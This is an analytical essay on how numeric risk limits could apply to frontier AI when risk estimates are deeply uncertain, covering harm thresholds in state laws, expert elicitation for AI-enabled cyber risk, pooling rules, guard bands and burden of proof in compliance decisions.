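# Applying numeric risk limits to AI when the risk estimates are deeply uncertain

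## What it means to comply with a numeric risk limit

A numeric risk limit is a stated maximum probability or frequency for a defined harm over a defined period. Aviation and nuclear power both use such limits. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert discussion at the 2025 AI Action Summit, gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which allows a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour for a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

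Researchers, companies and governments have asked whether such limits could also govern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The possible harms from these models include help with biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of human control over the models. Engineers assessing an aircraft can draw on long records and well-understood failure modes, but neither exists for severe AI harms, and credible estimates of their risk can differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Whether an AI system complies with a limit therefore depends heavily on how the assessor handles the disagreement between estimates.

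### The four parts of a limit

A usable limit specifies a harm, a probability, a period and the activity it covers. If any of these is missing, two honest assessors can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the limit has been exceeded.

Lawmakers have put most of their effort into defining the harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, define catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The computer scientist Stephen Casper explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that he and his co-authors borrowed these figures to define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack. Anthropic, the developer of the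 Claude models, has drafted a US bill with similar thresholds. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model when at least 50 people are at risk of imminent serious harm or death, or when the model threatens at least $1 billion of property damage.

The draft's figure of 50 people measures harm, and the draft uses the words "at risk" in place of a probability. A one-in-two chance of 50 deaths puts 50 people at risk, and so, in some sense, does a one-in-a-billion chance. Without a stated probability, the limit is easy to misread. Zeteo's opinion piece *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* took the draft to mean that a model may kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. That reading mistakes the size of a harmful event for a permitted number of casualties.

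Some analysts combine harm and probability into expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its size. Anterola and colleagues do this for cyberattacks. For each route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the average damage per success, then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. They warn that the result, an annual total over all routes, differs from the SB 53 figure, which refers to a single incident. A thousand attacks a year costing $1 million each add up to $1 billion of expected harm, though none of them is a catastrophe. A 1-in-10,000 annual chance of one $1 billion attack has an expected harm of only $100,000 a year. A limit on catastrophes and a limit on expected harm can therefore rank the same two systems in opposite order.

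The period a limit covers affects how strict it is. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, if it stays constant, comes to about 1 in 1,000 over a decade and 1 in 100 over a century. AI risk is unlikely to stay constant. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists rapid capability scaling among the features that set AI apart from older safety-critical industries, because technical improvements can suddenly shift the probabilities. An annual risk estimate for a model that a company releases in January therefore depends partly on a forecast of how the risk will change over the rest of the year.

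Drafters have the most room to be vague when they define the activity a limit covers. It might be one model, one release, everything a developer runs, or the whole industry. If ten developers each pose a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 a year and their risks are independent, the public faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. The form of release also matters. In the model that Anterola and colleagues use, the same AI system has a lower estimated harm behind gated access than on a public interface, and it can have a higher one if anyone may download and modify it.

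Compliance also depends on the baseline against which risk is measured. Many developers assess marginal risk, the difference that their own system makes compared with some reference situation, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they choose inconsistent references. Suppose that existing systems already produce a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year and a new one raises it by a twentieth. The new system adds a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within a limit of 1 in 10,000 on marginal risk, but if the same limit applied to total risk, the total would be more than ten times the limit.

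### One system, several verdicts

Suppose the limit for an AI-enabled catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year, and credible estimates of the risk range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 a year. A catastrophe here means an event above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold to which one developer's system materially contributes.

Some people who work on AI hold views near the top of that range. Zeteo quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Spread evenly over ten years, 10% is roughly 1 in 100 a year. The comparison is loose, since Hubinger was speaking of AI as a whole and of a far worse event than 50 deaths. By contrast, *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, gives little credence to AI systems acting on motives of their own, though it takes misuse by governments and criminals seriously.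 It offers no number, but an assessor who shared its doubts and also thought well of the defences against misuse could arrive at a very low estimate.

Suppose five assessors study the system and report annual risks of 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 50,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

| Reading of the five estimates | Result | Verdict against 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 in 1,000,000 | Passes |
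| Median | 1 in 50,000 | Passes |
| Mean | About 1 in 450 | Fails |
| Highest | 1 in 100 | Fails |
| Share of assessors below the limit | 3 of 5 | Passes by majority, fails at 95% |

Every row describes the same system. Its median risk estimate is one-fifth of the limit, but its mean is more than twenty times the limit. Changing the limit would not help much, because the median and the mean would still give different answers for any limit between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 450. If a law sets a precise limit but doesn't specify which statistic to compare with it, whoever does the calculation can decide whether the system complies.

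### A probability of a probability

The five assessors are uncertain in more than one way, and a coin is the easiest place to see it.

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of uncertainty that evidence can remove, because it comes from a lack of knowledge. The rest is chance variation in the world. A fair coin has only the second kind, so the probability of heads stays at 50% however much evidence you gather. Suppose instead that you are given one of two trick coins at random, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. The probability of heads on the first toss is still 50%. But if that toss lands heads, the probability that you have the coin that favours heads rises to 90%, and the probability of heads on the next toss rises to 82%.

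Before any toss of the trick coin, it makes sense to say that there is a 50% probability that its probability of heads is 90%. The 90% describes the coin, and the 50% describes what you know about it. Compliance claims also assign a probability to a statement about a probability, as in "We are 95% confident that the annual risk is below 1 in 10,000."

The two layers need to be kept apart because they can lead to opposite conclusions about compliance. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year, and an assessor is 90% sure that a system's safeguards work, which would put the annual risk of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000. She sees a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would raise the risk to 1 in 100. She can truthfully report 90% confidence that the system complies. But the overall probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the limit, and nearly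 all of it comes from the possible hidden flaw.

The analogy is imperfect because a coin can be tossed again and comes from a workshop with known proportions, while an AI catastrophe has no equivalent of the workshop. The "true risk" of a system is best understood as the figure a careful assessor would reach if she knew the missing facts, such as how well the safeguards hold and how many capable people want to get round them. One can reasonably doubt that every such question has a single well-defined answer.

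That doubt leads to deep uncertainty, the state in which experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities, or both. In the coin example, the assessors would disagree about how many kinds of coin the workshop makes, or whether the object is a coin at all. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, describe catastrophic AI risk in similar terms. They report that both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters are in dispute, and that analysts mostly respond by describing several scenarios and seldom use explicit probabilities. There is also no agreement on which kind of risk model suits which AI risk. Hubinger's view and the one in the Breakthrough Journal differ largely over which routes to catastrophe exist, and more data of the same kind would not resolve that disagreement.

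### Where numeric limits for AI stand

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the most influential proposal, observed that AI companies did not seem to use risk thresholds, meaning limits on the probability and severity of harm. Companies that had said what was too dangerous to release had used capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do. The paper recommended that risk thresholds inform these capability thresholds but not settle release decisions directly. A company would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then use risk modelling to estimate which capabilities would push the risk past that point, and then test its models for those capabilities.

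The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, took a similar view. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that risk thresholds provide "the most direct link between risk and societal impact" but are "currently challenging to implement", because historical data is lacking, failures may be unprecedented, and interactions between people and systems are hard to model. At the summit discussion that the OECD recorded, some participants objected that nuclear power was also novel when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. That is a fair reply to the complaint about novelty but a weaker one to the complaint about generality, since a reactor has one purpose and a general-purpose model has an open-ended number of uses. Participants also warned that a precise-looking probability can conceal a value judgement about how safe is safe enough.

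A good argument for writing the number down anyway is that a company without an explicit risk tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders then struggle to examine it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and scores the safety frameworks of twelve companies, all of which came in below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" instead of measurable conditions. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves room for the same vagueness. It asks signatories for a safety margin and, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes it, for clear and measurable thresholds of acceptable systemic risk, but it lets signatories choose the thresholds themselves.

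In 2026 researchers began to develop the missing methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, proposed thresholds based on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked causes with a probability attached to each link. Anterola and colleagues gave dollar figures for cyber risk, though they call their inputs illustrative, and found the evidence on biological risk too thin to support any number. Although theirs is one of the more quantitative proposals to date, it still bases its trigger for extra cyber safeguards on a capability. The safeguards apply when a model can complete a full simulated network attack, and they say this trigger would stand even if the harm calculation changed.

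Company practice has gone the same way. When OpenAI placed its Astra model at the "Critical" cybersecurity level in September 2026, the test was whether the model could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that the company was revising the framework behind that test. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence, and a safety review before each new stage. Reviewers judge whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access.

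At the start of December, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared numeric limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, rather than on risk, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The limits would be based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values, and the proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced.

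As of late 2026, statutes specify amounts of harm, companies set thresholds based on capability, and a limit of the form "1 in 10,000 a year" appears to remain a proposal. Jackson and colleagues found in September that threshold definitions were still "largely qualitative and/or capability-based", and that experts had not agreed on what state-of-the-art risk modelling is.

### The choices inside a compliance test

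Anyone who wants to apply such a limit to an AI system has to settle a series of questions, roughly in this order:

1. Where does the estimate come from, and why do competent people produce such different ones?
2. Who bears the doubt when the estimate lies near the limit?
3. Which number does the assessor compare with the limit: the median, the mean or an upper bound?
4. How confident must the assessor be that the true risk lies below the limit, and how much of that confidence can testing supply? Climate policy offers a precedent here, in carbon budgets that come with a stated probability.
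5. How large a margin should there be for known gaps in knowledge?
6. How far should the assessor widen a stated range, given how often such ranges have proved too narrow?
7. What rule decides the matter when experts can defend only a set of probabilities?
8. When may a measured capability take the place of a probability?
9. What is the default if nobody can produce a credible number at all?

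## How AI risk estimates are produced and why they differ so widely

Assessors estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe in two main ways. They either break the route to harm into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the results, or ask knowledgeable people how probable the whole event is. Both methods rely on expert judgement because there is no record of AI catastrophes to count, but the first makes it easier to see which judgements the answer depends on.

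The research organisation SaferAI has applied the first method to cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state's best cyber unit. For each, they estimated the annual economic damage without AI and how it would change if the attackers had AI of a given ability.

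### One estimate from start to finish

The most fully worked-out scenario is ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. A gang of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in a public-facing web application, copies the firm's files, locks the originals and demands payment. The expected damage per year is the number of gangs, times the number of attempts each gang makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from each success. Without AI, the best guesses were 10 gangs, 200 attempts, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage, which multiply to about $102 million a year.

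Each of these figures depends on further assumptions. To estimate the number of gangs, the researchers started with roughly 700 affiliates, the individuals and groups that use ransomware supplied by larger criminal operators. They assumed that about 200 of these were gangs of the right size and skill, that 40% of those went after firms of this size, that 40% of those both stole and locked data, and that 29% of those got in through a software flaw. That leaves about 10 gangs, but varying the shares within plausible limits gives anywhere from 1 to 40.

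The damage figure depends on sources that contradict each other. The security company Sophos reported an average ransom payment about four times the average from Coveware, a firm that handles ransomware cases. Two sources put the share of victims who pay at around 30%, which is the figure the researchers chose, while a Sophos survey found that 56% had paid and recovered their data.

They used two benchmarks, or standard tests, to account for AI. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. They ranked the tasks by difficulty, imagined an AI that could solve every task up to a given point in the ranking, and asked how each of the four factors would change if attackers had that AI. They also assumed that the attackers had bypassed any safeguards, so a developer's good safeguards don't lower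 the risk estimate.

Real models do not fit neatly on such a scale. The best performer on BountyBench that the researchers knew of had solved five tasks, which stood 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in their ranking of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones.

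The estimates for the ransomware scenario came from a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor at each of five levels of ability, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. Each expert had to give about 50 of these sets of numbers per round, which was so slow that the human experts covered only this scenario. For the other eight, the researchers used simulated experts by instructing a Claude model to reason as five kinds of security specialist. A human expert then checked the simulated values for implausible ones.

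The last step is Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's stated ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the results represents the experts' uncertainty about the annual damage.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that each draw takes all its factors from the same expert, because one person's estimates tend to be related. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks with a 1% chance of success each, and another expects 2 attacks with a 50% chance each. Both expect one successful attack, but averaging their factors separately and then multiplying gives 51 attacks with a 25.5% chance each, or about 13 successful attacks.

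### How uncertain the result is

The table gives the simulated experts' estimates of annual damage in the ransomware scenario, with a 5% chance that the true figure is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high value.

| Attackers' AI | Low | Most likely | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion | About 200 |
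| AI that can solve the hardest tasks used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion | About 96 |

Murray and colleagues report that across the nine scenarios, the distributions almost always widen as AI becomes more capable. The ransomware range widens in dollars, but the ratio of its high end to its low end falls by half, because the low end rises by a larger percentage. The ratio matters more for a numeric limit because it measures the factor by which an estimate could be wrong.

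The human experts' distributions grew heavier-tailed as AI capability rose, meaning that extreme values took up more of the probability relative to the middle. The mean was higher than at least three-quarters of the distribution. One would expect this from people judging the effects of AI that nobody had yet seen. The simulated experts showed no such pattern and disagreed with one another less than the humans did. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times theirs.

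The simulated experts' narrower ranges are not evidence of better knowledge. In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the modelled risk fell when attackers gained the AI of late 2025. The researchers explain that the simulated experts thought the AI of the time would hinder skilled attackers, and that they also failed to reproduce the lopsided ranges of the estimates without AI. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean, so part of the apparent fall in risk came from missing uncertainty. An assessor who compared the mean with a limit would have counted that part as an improvement in safety.

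The human experts' ranges have problems too. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range. Some of the nine experts did so consistently and others hardly at all, with correlations between distance from the others and width of range running from 0.08 to 0.8. This tests only consistency, since all nine could be wrong together.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as which defences to improve first. The models also estimate expected harm, which is an average and therefore a poor guide to catastrophes. For example, the $102 million in the ransomware scenario comes from about 128 successful attacks costing $0.8 million each. The high figure of $2.9 billion reflects uncertainty about the yearly average and doesn't give the probability of a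 single billion-dollar attack. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues concede that their approach probably underestimates total risk where rare, very large events cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling such events separately.

### Asking for the probability directly

Experts can also skip the steps and state a probability for the whole event. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is one such judgement. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected these judgements from domain experts and from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and the two groups' estimates differed.

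Direct judgement lets a forecaster allow for routes to catastrophe that no model includes. But if one forecaster says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in 100,000, a reader cannot tell from the figures whether the two disagree about the attackers, the defences or the AI.

Experts at SaferAI's workshop disagreed about particular factors. Some thought AI would bring new gangs into ransomware, because newcomers could work from old code that is already public. Others replied that a lack of technical skill is less of a barrier than the need to be accepted by an established criminal operator. One such operator, LockBit, had asked its affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Researchers could investigate how much that barrier matters. Murray and colleagues say a main reason to publish uncertain numbers is that doing so lets experts pinpoint where they disagree.

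AI developers also make risk estimates, but outsiders see little of them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, states that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for three kinds of risk: cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its approach to harmful manipulation is still at an early stage.

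The framework sets severity at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, but the probability is much harder to find. OpenAI expresses its risk estimates as tiers that describe what a model can do. In the second tier for biological and chemical weapons, for example, a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. None of the tiers has a probability attached, and most of those for loss of control are still exploratory. An outsider could learn that a model had reached the second tier without learning whether OpenAI thought the annual risk of catastrophe was 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, the first risk would be 100 times too high and the second would be 100 times lower than the limit.

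### Why the estimates stay apart

In a field with many accidents, experience would gradually bring the estimates closer together. The absence of catastrophes does this only weakly, because a decade without one is nearly as likely if the annual risk is 1 in 100 (about a 90% chance) as if it is 1 in 10,000 (99.9%).

Ordinary cybercrime produces data, but criminals seldom publicise failed attacks and victims often keep quiet about successful ones. An assessor estimating the success rate may therefore have a rough count of successes but no count of attempts.

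Attackers also change what they do. LockBit's ransomware brought in about $91 million from some 1,700 attacks in the United States between 2020 and May 2023, or about $53,000 an attack. After police disrupted the operation in early 2024, its affiliates' average takings fell to about $30,000 that year and about $5,000 the next. Another group, Cl0p, was known for both stealing and locking data but now increasingly just steals it.

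AI has sped up these changes. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. By that November, Anthropic had found a state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. An estimate made in the spring that assumed a person directed every attack would have been out of date by winter. Murray and colleagues also leave out how defenders would respond, because they think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. An assessor with more faith in defenders could accept all their other numbers and still estimate a lower risk.

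Multiplying uncertain factors compounds their uncertainty. Suppose each of four factors has a high value ten times its low value, with uncertainty that is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the product's high value will be about 100 times its low value. If the errors all go in the same direction, it will be 10,000 times its low value.

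The truth for cybercrime probably lies between the two, because a high success rate should attract more criminals. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge this link but leave it out to keep the model manageable, so the true range is probably wider than the one they calculate. In the cyber models, all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so no single estimate accounts for most of it.

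Better data would narrow all these gaps somewhat, but it would do much less to resolve the disagreement, described earlier, over which routes to catastrophe exist. SaferAI's models are networks of causes, which normally include a "leak" term, an allowance for routes that nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. Suppose the listed routes add up to a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. One assessor adds nothing for unlisted routes, while another thinks a new technology deserves an allowance of 1 in 1,000. They agree on the risk from the listed routes, but their totals differ by a factor of about 100, and only the first assessor's total is below a limit of 1 in 10,000.

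### How pooling can decide compliance

A regulator who consults several experts usually wants a single estimate, and how she combines their answers can determine whether the risk exceeds the limit. Suppose five experts put the annual risk of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of the five estimates is about 1 in 450. The geometric mean is the fifth root of their product. Because each estimate is 1 in a power of ten, you can find it by averaging the number of zeros. The estimates have six, five, four, three and two zeros, which average to four, so the geometric mean is 1 in 10,000. If the limit is also 1 in 10,000, the system just complies under the geometric mean but exceeds the limit more than twentyfold under the arithmetic mean.

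The argument for the arithmetic mean assumes that the five experts hold competing views of the world and that exactly one of them is right. If you have no idea which, each has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the overall probability of catastrophe is the ordinary average of their estimates. The same reasoning applied in the earlier example of safeguards with a possible hidden flaw.

Another advantage of arithmetic pooling is that the pooled risks of separate catastrophes sum to the pooled total risk. Suppose that one expert puts the risk of a biological catastrophe at 1 in 100 and of a cyber catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, while another gives the same two figures the other way round. Assume for simplicity that the two catastrophes cannot both happen. Both experts then put the total risk at about 1 in 99. Taking the geometric mean for each kind of catastrophe and adding the results gives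 1 in 500, which both experts would reject. The arithmetic mean gives about 1 in 99 whether you average before or after adding.

The geometric mean makes more sense when the experts are all estimating the same quantity and each is off by some multiple. If an expert is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the errors tend to cancel when you average orders of magnitude, as the geometric mean does. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest overestimates. In the example, the highest estimate accounts for 90% of the arithmetic mean, which would still have been 1 in 500 if the other four experts had all answered zero.

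Statisticians also like geometric pooling because, in its exact form, it gives the same answer whether the experts update on new shared evidence before or after pooling. The arithmetic mean very nearly has this property at probabilities this small, so the property is a weak reason for choosing between the two methods here.

Each rule gives a different person power over the result, as a few changes to the panel make clear.

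| Panel | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| The original five | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 450 |
| The least worried expert moves to 1 in a billion | About 1 in 40,000 | About 1 in 450 |
| The most worried expert moves to 1 in 10 | About 1 in 6,300 | About 1 in 50 |
| Five more experts join at 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 900 |

If experts' estimates are combined using the geometric mean, one very low estimate can bring a system under the risk limit, and a single estimate of zero makes the combined estimate zero. With the arithmetic mean, one high estimate can put almost any system over the limit.

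The better rule depends on why the experts disagree. Experts estimating the average ransom payment are measuring one quantity with imperfect data, so a geometric mean is reasonable. Disagreements about AI catastrophe, such as the one between Hubinger and the Breakthrough Journal essay, often come from conflicting views of how the world works. The arithmetic mean is therefore the better default for a limit on catastrophes. SaferAI's procedure in effect already uses it, because picking an expert at random for each draw gives every expert an equal share of the final distribution.

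Giving each expert equal weight is fair only if the panel is balanced, and neither pooling rule can correct for an unbalanced one. The last row of the table shows how much the choice of experts can change the result. SaferAI's nine human experts were a convenience sample, consisting of those who agreed to take part out of 43 approached. That is good enough for a first trial of a method, but a developer awaiting approval for a product would have a strong incentive to choose experts likely to give low risk estimates. A regulator who relies on pooled estimates should settle both the pooling rule and the method of choosing experts before anyone gives an estimate.

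## Who bears the doubt when an estimate lies near the limit

Even after a regulator pools her experts' answers into a single estimate, the true risk may lie on the other side of the limit from that estimate. Metrologists, who study measurement, face this problem whenever an inspector checks a shop scale or a wastewater sample against a legal limit. Their guidance on it, JCGM 106, appears in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML).

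### The two errors and the guard band

An inspector can mistakenly accept an item that breaches the limit or reject one that complies. A wrong acceptance usually hurts the buyer, who relies on the item, and a wrong rejection usually hurts the producer, who cannot sell it. Wrongly accepting a dangerous AI system could also hurt people who have never used it.

The simplest rule is to accept any item that measures within the limit. If an item measures right at the limit, the decision is as likely to be wrong as right. This matters little when measurements are precise. In an example from OIML, inspectors apply the rule to measuring instruments only when the uncertainty, at roughly 95% confidence, is no more than a third of the permitted error. Estimates of AI risk are much less precise than that.

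Inspectors can make one error rarer by moving the acceptance line away from the limit, but this makes the other error more common. The gap between the line and the limit is called the guard band, and its direction depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the producer must show that an item complies, the line sits inside the limit. By default, the international standard ISO 14253-1, as OIML described it in 2012, places the line two standard uncertainties inside. The standard uncertainty is the standard deviation of the possible true values around the estimate. An accepted item then has at most a 2.3% chance of breaching the limit.

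Speeding tickets work the other way, because the police must show that the driver broke the law. In OIML's example, a radar gun has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police need a reading of at least 107 km/h, so drivers with readings between 100 and 107 get the benefit of the doubt.

A regulator might also require strong evidence before finding either compliance or a breach. This would create an acceptance zone for estimates clearly below the limit, a rejection zone for estimates clearly above it, and an undecided zone between them, where the evidence is too weak for either finding.

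### A worked example

AI risk estimates differ by factors of ten, so it makes sense to measure their uncertainty in powers of ten. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on this logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of half a power of ten. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 is one power of ten below the limit, or two standard deviations, so there is about a 2% chance that the true risk exceeds the limit.

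The table shows what happens to other estimates when whoever bears the burden of proof must be 95% sure.

| Estimated annual risk | Chance of breach | Developer must prove compliance | Regulator must prove breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | Accept | Accept |
| 1 in 32,000 | 16% | Reject | Accept |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | Reject | Accept |
| 1 in 3,200 | 84% | Reject | Accept |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | Reject | Reject |

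If the developer must prove compliance, the regulator accepts only estimates below about 1 in 66,000. If the regulator must prove a breach, she can reject only estimates above about 1 in 1,500. Under the same limit, the highest acceptable estimate is therefore 44 times as high when the regulator bears the burden of proof.

A standard uncertainty of half a power of ten is optimistic. The high end of SaferAI's range for annual ransomware damage with the AI of late 2025 was about 200 times the low end, which implies a standard uncertainty of about 0.7 powers of ten. If the full spread of credible estimates in the running example, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, is a 90% range, the standard uncertainty is about 1.2 powers of ten. The undecided zone then covers the same range and includes almost every estimate anyone has proposed.

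A guard band also leaves out some of the uncertainty. OIML's method assumes that the quantity has an essentially unique true value and that the inspector has already corrected for known biases. OIML explicitly sets aside "completeness uncertainty", which comes from contributions to risk that nobody has analysed. For AI, those include unlisted routes to catastrophe, whose risk SaferAI's models set to zero. A regulator who computes a guard band from the spread of such a model's results therefore allows only for errors in the listed routes.

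### What chance of breach is acceptable

The 5% in the example was arbitrary, but a regulator can derive a figure from the losses the two errors would cause. Let *p* be the chance that a system breaches the limit, *A* the loss from a wrong acceptance and *R* the loss from a wrong rejection. Accepting has an expected loss of *p* × *A*, and rejecting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *R*. Accepting has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is less than *R* / (*A* + *R*).

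If a wrong acceptance is 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection, the highest acceptable chance of breach is 1/20, or 5%. The last column below again uses a standard uncertainty of half a power of ten.

| Cost of wrong acceptance relative to wrong rejection | Acceptable chance of breach | Highest acceptable estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 times | 20% | 1 in 26,000 |
| 19 times | 5% | 1 in 66,000 |
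| 99 times | 1% | 1 in 150,000 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 1 in 350,000 |

Someone who thinks a wrong acceptance is 999 times as bad as a wrong rejection requires an estimate only about five times lower than someone who thinks it is 19 times as bad. Keeping the ratio at 19 but raising the standard uncertainty to 1.2 powers of ten lowers the highest acceptable estimate about fifteenfold, to 1 in a million. Disagreements about the uncertainty can therefore matter more than disagreements about how bad the errors are.

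The rule treats all breaches as equally bad, which is a serious simplification. True risks of 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 100 both breach the limit, but the second makes a catastrophe 90 times as likely. A 5% chance of a breach is therefore much worse if the breach would probably be enormous.

People also disagree about which losses to count. A wrong rejection loses whatever good the system would have done during the delay, perhaps in medicine or in defending computer networks, and nobody can measure that before release. A developer will also count its lost revenue. If it expects to bear only a tenth of the harm from a wrong acceptance, then an error that is 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection for society is only 1.9 times as bad for the developer, which would then tolerate a 34% chance of breach.

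Competition makes it even harder to agree on how bad each kind of error would be. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company later cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. According to InfoCom, the company says it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A rival that proceeds regardless makes a wrong rejection worse, because the cautious developer falls behind. It also makes caution seem less beneficial, because some of the harm may happen anyway.

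This argument is weaker than it looks because every developer can make it about the others, and if they all act on it, total risk goes up. Rivals also don't always press ahead. Anthropic delayed pre-training its new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it described as independent of any safety incidents. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but only if overall risk doesn't increase. That condition is sensible, but someone has to estimate overall risk to apply it, and a company that wants to relax its requirements has an interest in finding no increase.

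### When developers assess themselves

A developer can get under a limit without lying. Suppose a system's true risk is 1 in 10,000, and a risk model built in good faith has a 5% chance of giving an estimate low enough to pass. If the developer runs five such models with independent errors, there is a 23% chance that at least one estimate will be low enough. Each model may be defensible, and the developer may sincerely think the most favourable one is the best.

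Whether an estimate breaches a limit can depend even on the assumed shape of its uncertainty. LabRulez's *Use of uncertainty in compliance*, a summary of guidance for laboratories, describes a sample that measured 3.3 nanograms per gram against a limit of 2, under a rule that requires 95% confidence before declaring a breach. The sample passes under a lognormal distribution, whose longer upper tail puts the acceptance line at 3.6, but fails under a normal distribution, which puts the line at about 3.2. An assessor of AI risk has far more choices to make, including which of two sources to believe when their figures for the average ransom payment differ by a factor of four.

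Many experts expect these choices to favour developers. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 166 of the 379 experts invited, collected in autumn 2024. Participants generally agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set and evaluated, and that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below them. The survey did not measure how often companies underestimate risks in this way. It also had no question on whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have made respondents seem more favourable to them than they were.

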